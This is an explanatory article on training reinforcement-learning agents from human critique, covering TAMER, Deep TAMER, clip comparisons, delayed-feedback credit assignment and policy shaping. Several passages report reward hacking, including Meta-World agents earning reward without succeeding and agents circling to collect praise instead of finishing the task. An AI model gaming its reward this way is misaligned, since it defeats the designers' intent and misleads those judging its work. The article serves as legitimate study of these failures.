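# Training agents by human critique: scores, preferences and the mental effort of the trainer

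## What the trainer does and what the agent has to infer

In critique-based interactive reinforcement learning, a person (the trainer) watches a computer program (the agent) act and judges what it did. The agent changes its behaviour to earn better judgements. The trainer may be an expert, a volunteer or a paid worker, and doesn't need to know how to program. Researchers have trained simulated robots and video-game players this way, and a version of the method now helps to train language models such as ChatGPT.

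The trainer's judgements follow some rule that the agent cannot observe. Each judgement takes a person's time and attention, so much of the field's technical work goes into estimating that rule from a limited number of judgements.

### The agent and its reward

In Button Press, a robot arm has to learn to press a button. The task belongs to Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks that researchers still use to test new methods, as in *PAWS* (2026). At each short step of the simulation, the agent receives the state, a description of its situation. According to *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), the state is a list of 39 numbers that cover the position of the gripper, how far open it is, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same readings from the previous step, and the location of the goal. The agent responds with an action of four numbers,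 three to move the gripper through space and one to set its fingers.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An untrained policy is close to random, so at first the arm waves about. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, and a segment is a short clip from it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer also supplies a reward function, which gives every state and action a number. The agent adjusts its policy to make the sum of these numbers over time as large as possible. The simplest reward for the robot arm pays out only when the button goes down, and *PRIMT* (2025) describes the task's reward as typically of this sparse kind. But an arm that moves at random may almost never hit the button, and until it does, a sparse reward gives it nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add partial credit. The formula for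 Button Press in *Meta-World* (2019) comes down to this, where *d* is the distance from gripper to button:

- reward = 2*A*, if *d* is greater than 0.05;
- reward = 2*A* + 8*B*, if *d* is 0.05 or less.

*A* rises towards 1 as the gripper nears the button with its fingers in the right position, and *B* rises towards 1 as the button nears its fully pressed position. For this one button-pressing task, somebody had to choose the threshold, the weights 2 and 8, and the exact shapes of *A* and *B*.

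### Why people judge behaviour at all

Reward functions like this one are hard to get right. Meta-World's developers first wrote a single reward for picking up and placing an object, then adapted it to the other tasks by deleting steps. McLean and colleagues report that on some tasks an agent could optimise the adapted reward for ever without reaching a high success rate. The developers then wrote 50 new functions, with which a standard learning algorithm succeeds roughly 90% of the time on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Loopholes remain. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) reports that the method with the highest total reward on the door-opening task had a relatively low success rate, and attributes this to an imprecise reward function. This kind of failure, where an agent collects reward in a way the designer did not intend, is called reward hacking.

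These are simulations, where a program can read the exact position of every object. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) points out that most real environments have no instruments to supply such readings. For other tasks, it is unclear what to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that a true reward function may not exist when the goal is a matter of taste.

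People can often recognise good behaviour even if they could not write down the reward or perform the task themselves. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, mention flying a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert, and steering many robots at once, which no simple set of controls allows. Someone who can do neither may still be able to tell whether the task was done well. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, who can help athletes without being able to play at their level.

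There is some direct evidence that the trainer's skill does not limit the agent's. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play a bowling video game, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's score. This was a modest standard, since each trainer's score was an average over two games played partly to get familiar with the game.

### Once round the loop

Training repeats a short cycle. The agent acts according to its current policy. For example, the arm swings towards the button and stops above it. The trainer watches and judges. A learning algorithm stores the judgement with the states and actions it seems to concern, and uses it to correct the feedback model, the agent's running estimate of how the trainer judges. The agent then shifts its policy towards behaviour that the feedback model rates highly. In the next round, the arm comes closer to the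 button and the trainer judges again.

The feedback model also predicts judgements for situations the trainer has never seen, so the trainer can shape much of the agent's behaviour with only a few judgements. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

Designs differ in how the agent uses the model. In TAMER, the method of Knox and Stone, the agent picks the action for which the model predicts the most approval. Christiano and colleagues use the model's predictions in place of the missing reward function and run ordinary reinforcement learning on them. In their method, the agent keeps acting while judgements are collected and the model is refitted, so it doesn't have to wait for the trainer.

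The trainer has to keep judging throughout training, because some behaviour does not exist at the start. For example, nobody can judge where a robot moves a block until the robot has learned to grasp one (*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, 2022).

### Three forms of judgement

With live scores, the trainer watches the agent in real time and responds to its behaviour with a number. Knox and Stone had their trainers press "p" for approval and "n" for disapproval. Trainers who taught a simulated car to climb a hill were instructed to respond immediately after the behaviour, and never to an action they only expected. Trainers of a Tetris player could press a key several times for emphasis, or give no feedback on a move. Other systems collect graded scores, for example from 0 to 10.

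After the agent finishes, the trainer can go through a recording of its trajectory and mark the good and bad parts. For example, the trainer might mark a robot arm's approach to a button as good and its swerve at the end as bad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of this type by Cui and Niekum, in which a few cuts in the recording yield labels for many states and actions. The word "critique" often means this form of feedback, but in its wider sense it covers any judgement of behaviour that the agent has already produced.

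**Comparisons of clips.** In each request, called a query, the trainer sees two clips and chooses the better one. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds and also let people call the pair equal or impossible to compare. Cao and colleagues had five volunteers use the left and right arrow keys to compare clips of a robot arm opening a window, and asked them to avoid ties. Comparing written answers later became a standard way to train language models. Metz and colleagues remark that people now often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from comparisons alone.

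### Demonstrations, advice and taking over

Surveys such as *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) list other ways to help a learning agent separately from critique. In a demonstration, the person steers the arm to the button and the agent records what to imitate. Action advice suggests what to do in a given situation, such as "when you are above the button, move down". Both require the trainer to know the right action, as *CueLearner* (2025) stresses, while judging past behaviour does not.

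A person can also take over the controls when the arm is about to fail and hand them back afterwards. *Easy-IIL* (2026) measures the burden on that person as the share of all recorded actions that they performed. This measure doesn't apply to critique, because the trainer performs none of the actions.

A drawback of judging is that it carries little information. When the trainer presses "n", the agent learns that something was wrong, but not which of the many other actions would have been right. A demonstration shows the agent which action to take at every step. However, Kaufmann and colleagues note that agents trained on demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. Many systems combine the two, using demonstrations to get the agent started and judgements to refine what it learned.

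### What the agent has to infer

Knox and Stone state the problem for live scores in a compact form. The trainer has a feedback function *H*, which assigns a number to every state *s* and action *a*. The agent builds an estimate of it, written *Ĥ*. The estimate does not have to reproduce the trainer's numbers. It is good enough if it puts the actions in the same order:

*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*₁) > *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*₂) exactly when *H*(*s*, *a*₁) > *H*(*s*, *a*₂).

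Suppose the trainer would give 0.9 for pushing the button and 0.1 for backing away from it. An agent that estimates 0.3 and 0.2 gets both scores wrong but still pushes the button, because it gives pushing the higher score.

Even the order is hard to recover, because the agent receives only scattered samples of *H*. Trainers stay silent most of the time. Knox and Stone have the agent learn nothing from silence, because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention or may already be satisfied.

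The samples also arrive late. If the arm takes ten steps a second and the trainer needs half a second to react, the arm takes five more actions before the trainer presses the key. The agent has to work out which earlier action the trainer was judging, a problem known as credit assignment. In Knox and Stone's experience, a trainer can label individual actions when they are several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second.

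Trainers' answers are also noisy. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Errors at around that rate can seriously harm training. Cao and colleagues trained agents on Button Press with a simulated teacher that chose the wrong clip 10% of the time. An established comparison method succeeded 16% of the time, against 100% for an agent with access to the true reward. With 15% wrong answers, the method's success rate fell to 2.3%. Agents that began with a rough hand-written reward and used the comparisons only to correct it did much better, succeeding 98.8% of the time with 10% wrong answers and 46% with 15%.

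An odd answer from the trainer may reflect a preference rather than an error. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to trajectories that the task's reward function scored about the same. The paper takes this as a sign of preferences that the reward function misses, but careless ratings would look much the same to the agent.

*H* may also change during training. Knox and Stone suspect that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same action earns less praise later, though they did not test this. Metz and colleagues add exhaustion to the conditions that affect a trainer's judgement.

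### What judging costs

The trainer's burden depends on the number of judgements and on the time and mental effort each one takes. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query and answered several hundred to several thousand queries per task, which came to between 30 minutes and five hours. In the standard set-up for Button Press that Cao and colleagues describe, a scripted program answers 5,000 queries. At the contractors' pace, a person would need roughly four to seven hours to teach the arm to press a button. According to *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, some Meta-World tasks have taken up to 50,000 simulated answers, which would take a person more than 40 hours at the same pace.

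Reducing one part of the trainer's effort can increase another. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips, which are quick to watch. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had shown people whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues warn that comparisons reduce the amount of feedback but may demand more time or thought for each choice.

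Mental effort is the hardest part to observe, because two judgements that take the same time can differ in how much the trainer has to hold in mind. Researchers usually ask people about it afterwards. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, participants who had rated trajectories put their workload at 2.05 on a questionnaire scale from 1 to 7. Such figures are scarce because many experiments involve no outside trainers. Muslimani and Taylor's review of work on comparisons from 2012 to 2024, cited in the same paper, found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than the authors. A scripted teacher responds instantly and without effort, so an experiment that uses one can count judgements but cannot measure the time or effort they would take a person.

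## Learning a feedback model from live scores

TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", is a simple example of an agent learning from a person's live scores. Knox and Stone left out the task's own reward and had the agent learn a model of the trainer's scores, which it could keep using after the trainer left. Earlier systems usually treated the scores as one more reward. In Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen, for example, the agent added the person's scores to the task's reward and tried to maximise the total.

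### The learning loop

The agent fits its feedback model *Ĥ* to predict the trainer's scores. It does this by supervised learning, which means learning from examples that come with the correct answer. Each example is a state and an action, and the correct answer is the trainer's score.

Knox and Stone used a linear model. A program describes the state and action by a list of numbers called features, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

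*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

In Tetris, where an action is the final placement of a falling piece, the features measure how the placement changes the board. With all weights at zero, the agent predicts the same score for every action. It then repeats three steps:

1. The agent checks whether the trainer has given a score *h* since the last time step.
2. If so, it subtracts its own prediction from *h* and shifts the weights to make the difference smaller.
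3. It observes the new state, predicts the score of each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

The step size controls how far the weights move after each score. With small steps, a single mistaken key press does little damage, but the model's predictions won't reach the trainer's actual scores in a short session. This is acceptable because the model only has to rank the actions correctly. Updating the weights one score at a time also makes recent scores count for more than old ones. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, consider this an advantage, because the trainer's standards probably change during a session.

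### Why the agent looks only one step ahead

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent values an action by a sum of rewards over time:

*R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …

*R*₀ is the immediate reward, *R*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. TAMER in effect sets *γ* to 0, so the agent compares actions only by the immediate score it expects for each.

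Knox and Stone justify this by how people judge actions. A programmed reward may come long after the action that earned it, so the algorithm has to trace it back through many steps. A person can foresee an action's consequences and respond at once. For example, a Tetris trainer who sees a piece cover a hole can press "n" immediately, several moves before the hole causes trouble. If every score already accounts for the future, the action with the highest predicted score is the best one, and the algorithm doesn't need to add up later scores.

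Later experiments gave a different reason for not adding up scores, which is that people tend to praise more than they criticise. Suppose a trainer gives a simulated robot two points when it moves towards a goal and takes away one when it moves back. The robot gains a point each time it goes back and forth. Reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the points, so an agent that adds up all future scores does best by never arriving. Knox and Stone found that most people training an agent in a small maze created at least one such loop. Agents did best when the discount factor was low, and their performance collapsed as it approached 1.

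### Silence and exploration

TAMER learns nothing from time steps the trainer leaves unscored. This matters most late in training, when people press the keys much less often even though *H* may not have changed. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the number of time steps that trainers scored rose early in training and then fell sharply. If the agent counted each unscored step as a zero, a long silence would pull its predictions for good actions back towards zero, and it could lose what the trainer had taught it.

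The drawback is that silence sometimes carries information. Zhang and colleagues describe research showing that some trainers mainly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mainly punish. When a trainer who mainly punishes says nothing, the agent is probably doing well. Instructions can also change what silence means. In one experiment, Cederborg and others told some trainers that the agent would take their silence as approval, and told others that it would take it as disapproval. The agent performed well only if it interpreted silence the way its trainer had been told it would. TAMER doesn't have to guess what silence means, but it ignores most of what the trainer sees.

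A learner that always takes the action it rates highest risks never trying a better one. Ordinary reinforcement learning deals with this by adding some random actions. Knox and Stone found that they could usually leave these out, because the trainer's criticism makes the agent explore. Suppose the agent in Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task, predicts feedback of 0.3 for accelerating right and 0.1 for accelerating left. If the trainer keeps pressing "n" while the car accelerates right, the prediction for right eventually drops below 0.1 and the agent tries left. This fails if the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists.

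Early criticism can also make an agent abandon an action permanently. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to teach a wheeled humanoid robot called Nexi to approach an object, turn away from it or keep a certain distance. Their model predicted scores from those given in similar past situations. They moved each prediction closer to zero the less the past situation resembled the present one, so that one or two bad scores would not make the robot avoid an action everywhere.

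### Sharing a score among recent actions

In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could score each placement before the next. Even that pace may be uncomfortable, since most participants who labelled a game-playing agent's actions in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) wanted at least 1.5 to 3 seconds for each one. In Mountain Car, the agent chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, far too fast for trainers to label each one.

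Knox and Stone handle this with a probability density *f* over the trainer's delay, the time between an action and the score it prompts. They assume that each score is about a single time step, but that the agent can't tell which. The credit of a step is the probability that it was the one. For a step that began *t*ᵢ seconds before the score and ended *t*ᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, this is the area under the density between those two times:

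*c*ᵢ = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, from *x* = *t*ᵢ₋₁ to *x* = *t*ᵢ

The credits of all the steps add up to 1. Since people can't react instantly, Knox and Stone always give zero probability to delays below 0.2 seconds.

For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The density is then 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 per second inside this window and zero outside it. If the score arrives just as a step ends, the last four steps receive the following credit:

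| Time before the score | Part of the step inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The agent multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds the results and makes one update with the sum. For example, a simplified car could have just two features, one that equals 1 when the car accelerates left and one that equals 1 when it accelerates right. Each is otherwise 0. (The real agent's features also describe the car's position and speed.) The current weights are 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right, so the agent prefers right. The car accelerates left for two steps and right for two steps, and then the trainer presses "p", which gives a score of 1.

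The two left steps have a combined credit of 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75, and the two right steps have 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. The model therefore predicted a score of 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.25, which is 0.75 too low. With a step size of 0.2, the new weights are:

- left: 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.3125;
- right: 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375.

The agent still prefers right, but the gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.125. After three more scores like this one, it would prefer left. Right also received a little praise that the trainer may not have meant for it. Knox and Stone expect such errors to do little harm because the credit is spread over several steps.

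It is less clear how accurate the delay window has to be. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that existing algorithms that treated delayed scores as immediate could learn worse with human feedback than without it. The paper's own method allowed for delay and worked even when the real delays followed a different distribution from the one it assumed. But *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which a small change in the assumed timing greatly affected performance. Researchers still choose the window by trial. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), an agent on a navigation task succeeded 69%, 71% and 76% of the time with windows of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 second. The results had a standard deviation of more than 40 percentage points, so these differences don't show that one window is better.

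Some scores fall outside any such window because people give them in advance. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, compare this to shouting at a child who is walking towards a dangerous street. A delay model can only assign a score to past actions, so it assigns this one to whatever the agent did just before. To fix this, Knox and colleagues had the robot announce its next action aloud and gave the trainer two extra buttons for scoring the announcement. This was a prototype, and they had not yet compared it with ordinary TAMER.

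Physical robots also add a delay. Nexi needed time to change speed, so the trainer saw each new action start after the robot had recorded its start, and the robot could credit a score to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues lengthened turns to 2.5 seconds and other actions to 1.5 seconds to give the trainer time to see and score each one.

### Results in Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Each practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone report the third. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone compare this with published results for programs that learned without a trainer:

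| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned much faster, but the best programs eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. The linear model may have limited the agent's play, or people may not be able to convey enough with two keys, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The comparison counts only the agent's games, not the trainers' two practice runs.

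The Mountain Car results were closer. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two with Sarsa, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learned from a penalty of 1 for every time step before the car reached the top. They tuned one version of Sarsa to do well over the first three episodes and another to do well over 20. On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the first version. They beat the second for the first five episodes and then performed about as well as it did.

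The agents' performance depended a good deal on the trainer. Agents taught by the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while agents taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. Some of this gap is probably luck, because Knox and Stone picked the best and worst trainers by their results in these same runs. Technical knowledge does not seem to explain the gap, since the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or marginally better.

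### Deep TAMER and what it needed from trainers

A linear model depends on a programmer to choose useful features. In the video game Bowling, the agent in *Deep TAMER* had to learn from the last two screen images, a state of 51,200 numbers. A neural network can find its own features in images, but it normally needs far more examples than a person can supply.

The researchers reduced how much the network had to learn from people by training part of it beforehand. They ran the game with random actions and trained this part to compress each pair of images into 100 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. Only a small network that took these numbers as input learned from the scores. The agent also stored every score with the actions it might refer to, and trained on stored scores about twice a second, whether or not the trainer was pressing keys.

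The learning rule changed as well. TAMER compares each score with a credit-weighted mixture of predictions. Deep TAMER compares it with the prediction for each recent state and action separately, and tries to reduce this loss:

*c* × (*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) − *h*)²

Here *c* is the credit from the delay model, so the score pulls hardest on the actions it most likely refers to.

In the bowling experiment, the nine trainers first practised for ten minutes and then gave roughly one score per second. On average, their agents outplayed them after seven minutes of training. Another nine people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned no useful policy. Two of the leading reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time also failed, even after 50 to 100 million steps. The paper tested only this game.

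The trainers scored actions more slowly than assumed in the delay model. They tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, which happened two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. A density that Knox and Stone had suggested for quick reactions gives about 1% of the credit or less to actions more than two seconds old. A uniform window reaching back four seconds gives such actions more than half, and agents trained with it scored better.

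### Whether trainers really look ahead

TAMER treats each score as what Knox and colleagues call "a complete judgment on the quality of recent actions". The trainer does the long-term part of credit assignment by considering future consequences when choosing a score, so the agent can ignore them.

That can be hard for a trainer in Mountain Car, where the car can't drive straight up the hill and must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A trainer who doesn't understand this will press "n" when the car drives away from the goal, instead of praising it, and an agent that looks only one step ahead can't discover that backing up helps later. Differences in trainers' understanding could explain part of the gap between the best and worst trainers, although Knox and Stone did not test this.

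The bowling trainers waited for the pins to fall before scoring, rather than looking ahead in this way. Their scores worked much like an ordinary delayed reward, and the agent had to learn which of about 75 recent time steps had earned it. It managed this because a ball takes only a few seconds to reach the pins. When results take minutes to appear, the trainer has to predict them, or the window of possible time steps becomes too wide to be useful. Knox and Stone had already listed tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results as a question for future work.

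Alternatively, the agent can do the looking ahead. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone tested this in a maze with 30 positions. Each time the agent reached the goal, they sent it back to the start and continued the task, which removed the incentive to avoid the goal. Agents then learned well whether they gave later scores no weight or nearly full weight. With nearly full weight, there was also evidence that the agent learned where the goal was and not just a sequence of moves, so it coped better when the maze changed. Knox and Stone write that the trainer of an agent that ignores later scores "is forced to micromanage the agent's behavior", because such an agent needs to be told what to do in every situation.

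Their look-ahead agent had advantages that are hard to reproduce outside a small maze. It started with a model of where each move would lead, and it updated the value of every position about 40 times per move. When the researchers had it focus these updates on nearby positions, as algorithms for larger tasks commonly do, it performed worse. Some evidence suggests that looking ahead can work in harder tasks too. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes good results on difficult visual tasks from GUIDE, which feeds live scores to ordinary reinforcement learning as a steady stream of rewards.

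The trainer's foresight may not have to be very accurate. *MONA* (2025) studied agents that consider only the near future and rely on an overseer's approval for the rest. In one experiment, the researchers calculated each action's long-term value, added random errors and used the result as the approval. Agents behaved as intended more consistently when the errors were small, but even with large errors, the researchers could get good results by choosing how many steps ahead the agent looked. A person's errors, however, are unlikely to be random. A trainer who misunderstands Mountain Car will make the same mistake every time the car backs up, and the repeated scores will reinforce it.

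Researchers also disagree about what the scores in TAMER stand for. Zhang and colleagues read a score as the long-term value of an action, assuming that the agent behaves as the trainer wants from then on. Two years earlier, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) had read it as a reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes TAMER as replacing the task's reward, and contrasts it with policy shaping and COACH, which use people's scores to adjust the policy directly.

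## What a score refers to: reward, correctness or improvement

When a trainer presses "p", the agent receives +1. The number could be a reward to add to later rewards, a judgment that the action was correct, or a sign that the agent did better than usual. Each interpretation leads to a different learning algorithm, and people don't always score in a way that fits any of the three interpretations.

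### How people use scores

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a small kitchen, pick up and put down objects, and use one object on another. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. At any moment, a participant could drag the mouse to send Sophie a number between −1 and 1, or click on an object, such as the bowl, to mark the message as about that object. The instructions described the messages as feedback and explained that participants could not tell Sophie what to do. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward for each action.

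All but one of the participants succeeded. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, so they weren't all beginners.

Many participants used the scores to suggest what the robot, Sophie, should do next. Thomaz and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 participants gave a positive score to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing it. Leaving the object there is no part of baking a cake, so the score only makes sense as a hint to pick it up. But the algorithm ignored which object a score was about and treated every score, including these hints, as a reward for what Sophie had just done.

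Participants also praised more than they criticised. On average, 69.8% of their scores were positive, and most people already leaned this way in the first quarter of training, when the robot was usually wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on criticism because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it.

People changed how they scored as they worked out how the robot learned. In the study by Thomaz and colleagues, the number of scores per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected scores to become rarer as the novelty wore off. Some participants said they had realised that their feedback was helping even when the robot didn't respond at once. Many stopped clicking on particular objects after noticing that it made no difference.

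One response is to give each kind of message its own channel. Thomaz and colleagues planned a version of the game in which the right mouse button was for guidance. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) reports that Thomaz and Breazeal later found that a separate button for encouragement made people less likely to use scores to encourage the agent. Even then, the algorithm has to interpret the remaining scores.

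### A reward to add up

The simplest choice is to treat scores as ordinary rewards and have the agent maximise their discounted sum. Whether praise then keeps the agent from finishing depends on the discount factor. Suppose the robot from the previous section, which earns two points for a step towards the goal and loses one for a step back, is one step from the goal. If it goes in, it gets 2 points and the episode ends. If it steps back and forth for ever, it gets

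−1 + 2*γ* − *γ*² + 2*γ*³ − … = (2*γ* − 1) ÷ (1 − *γ*²)

| Discount factor *γ* | Entering the goal | Stepping back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4.21 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 49.2 |

With a discount factor of 0.7, the robot enters the goal. At 0.99, it stays outside unless the trainer adds a bonus of more than 47 points for arriving. At 1, no bonus is large enough, because the robot can collect unlimited points by stepping back and forth.

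Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), call this the "positive circuits" problem. They looked at the scores of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more praise than criticism, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

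To see how an agent that adds up scores responds to human praise, Knox and Stone ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the scores predicted by the feedback models of the 19 Mountain Car trainers. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents ended up failing to reach the top of the hill within the time limit. With a factor of 0.99, 18 failed. The researchers watched five of the agents trained with a factor of 1, and all five were driving in circuits. The failing agents generally collected more predicted praise than the successful ones, so poor learning was not the cause.

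These trainers had originally taught agents that considered only the immediate score, so they might have scored differently if they had seen an agent going round in circles. The 42 trainers in the maze experiment did see how their agents responded, and many changed how they scored. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers criticised more than they praised, and one trainer at 0.9 reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. Even so, 35 of the 42 feedback models contained a profitable loop, including half of those from trainers who had mostly criticised. At every discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than the others.

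A designer could prevent such loops by making every score negative, so that the agent would try to end the episode quickly. Knox and Stone reject this because it assumes that every ending is good. If an episode can also end with the robot falling down the stairs, the trainer needs a way to mark that ending as bad.

Their preferred fix is to send the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal. After training agents this way, the researchers blocked the shortest route. Of the 19 agents successfully trained with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 found another way to the goal, but no agent with a factor below 0.9 did.

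Even with this fix, agents that focused their updates on nearby positions took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for agents that updated every position equally. Knox and Stone suspect that praise made familiar positions look valuable, while positions the agent had never considered kept their starting value of zero. The agent therefore kept returning to where it had already been.

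### A label of correctness

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), avoid the loops by not turning scores into rewards at all. They treat each score as a label, "right" or "wrong", for the action the agent has just taken. The trainer's consistency *C* is the probability that a label is correct. If *D* is the number of "right" labels for an action in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

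*P* = *C*ᴰ ÷ (*C*ᴰ + (1 − *C*)ᴰ)

For a trainer who is correct 80% of the time and has given an action two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this comes to 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.94.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence. Before any labels, the action is as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each "right" label from this trainer multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and each "wrong" label divides them by 4. Two "right" labels give odds of 16 to 1, and so do twelve "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones. Labels from a trainer with *C* = 0.5, who is right half the time, leave the odds at 1 to 1.

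The agent also learns from the task's reward, and it multiplies the probabilities from the two sources. Suppose its own experience gives a probability of 0.4 to going left and 0.6 to going right. The trainer has twice labelled going left as correct, which gives it a probability of 0.94, and has not labelled going right, which leaves it at 0.5. The products are 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.376 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Scaled to add up to 1, they give a 56% chance of going left, so the two labels changed the agent's preference.

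Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program in place of the trainer. They scored each agent by how much more reward it collected than an agent without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible. When the program labelled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while adding the labels to the task's reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. But when the program labelled half the actions and was correct 80% of the time, two of the three rival methods did better than policy shaping in Pac-Man.

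The agent that treated labels as rewards also got stuck in loops, which affected the comparison. In Frogger, this happened whenever a label was worth more than 1 point, so the researchers had to keep its labels at 1 point. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost came near.

Policy shaping needs an estimate of *C*, the probability that a label is correct. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it used the labels so little that it learned about as slowly as an agent without a teacher. Assuming that the teacher was always correct sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating *C* can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. They also left out delays in labelling, so the method assumes that the agent knows which action each label is about.

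Cederborg and colleagues then tried policy shaping with 26 volunteers, who labelled the moves in recorded Pac-Man games. The recording paused after each move, which removed the problem of delay. The agent assumed that people were correct 70% of the time. Over 1,000 games of learning, agents had these average scores:

| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program | 444 | 372 |
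| People | 462 | 413 |

The people did better than the program because they could recognise several ways to win. The program recognised only one winning policy and labelled any departure from it as wrong, even when the move was good. The result shows that the people's labels were good enough for the method to work, but not that people are better than every simulated teacher, because this weakness is specific to that program.

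The volunteers left about 30% of moves unlabelled. Cederborg and colleagues' own results on how to interpret this silence differ from the account by Zhang and colleagues in the previous section. Treating silence as approval worked better even when trainers had been told that the agent would take it as disapproval. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that the recorded moves were better than random, so an agent could also learn more by assuming that they were all good than by assuming that they were all bad. If the recorded player had been worse, treating silence as criticism might have worked better.

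Zhang and colleagues list policy shaping among the methods that treat feedback as a reward, although Griffith and colleagues designed it as an alternative to them. One practical difference is that the agent can't accumulate reward by going back and forth. Each label describes a single action in a single state, so a second "right" label only makes the agent more certain about that action.

### A sign of improvement

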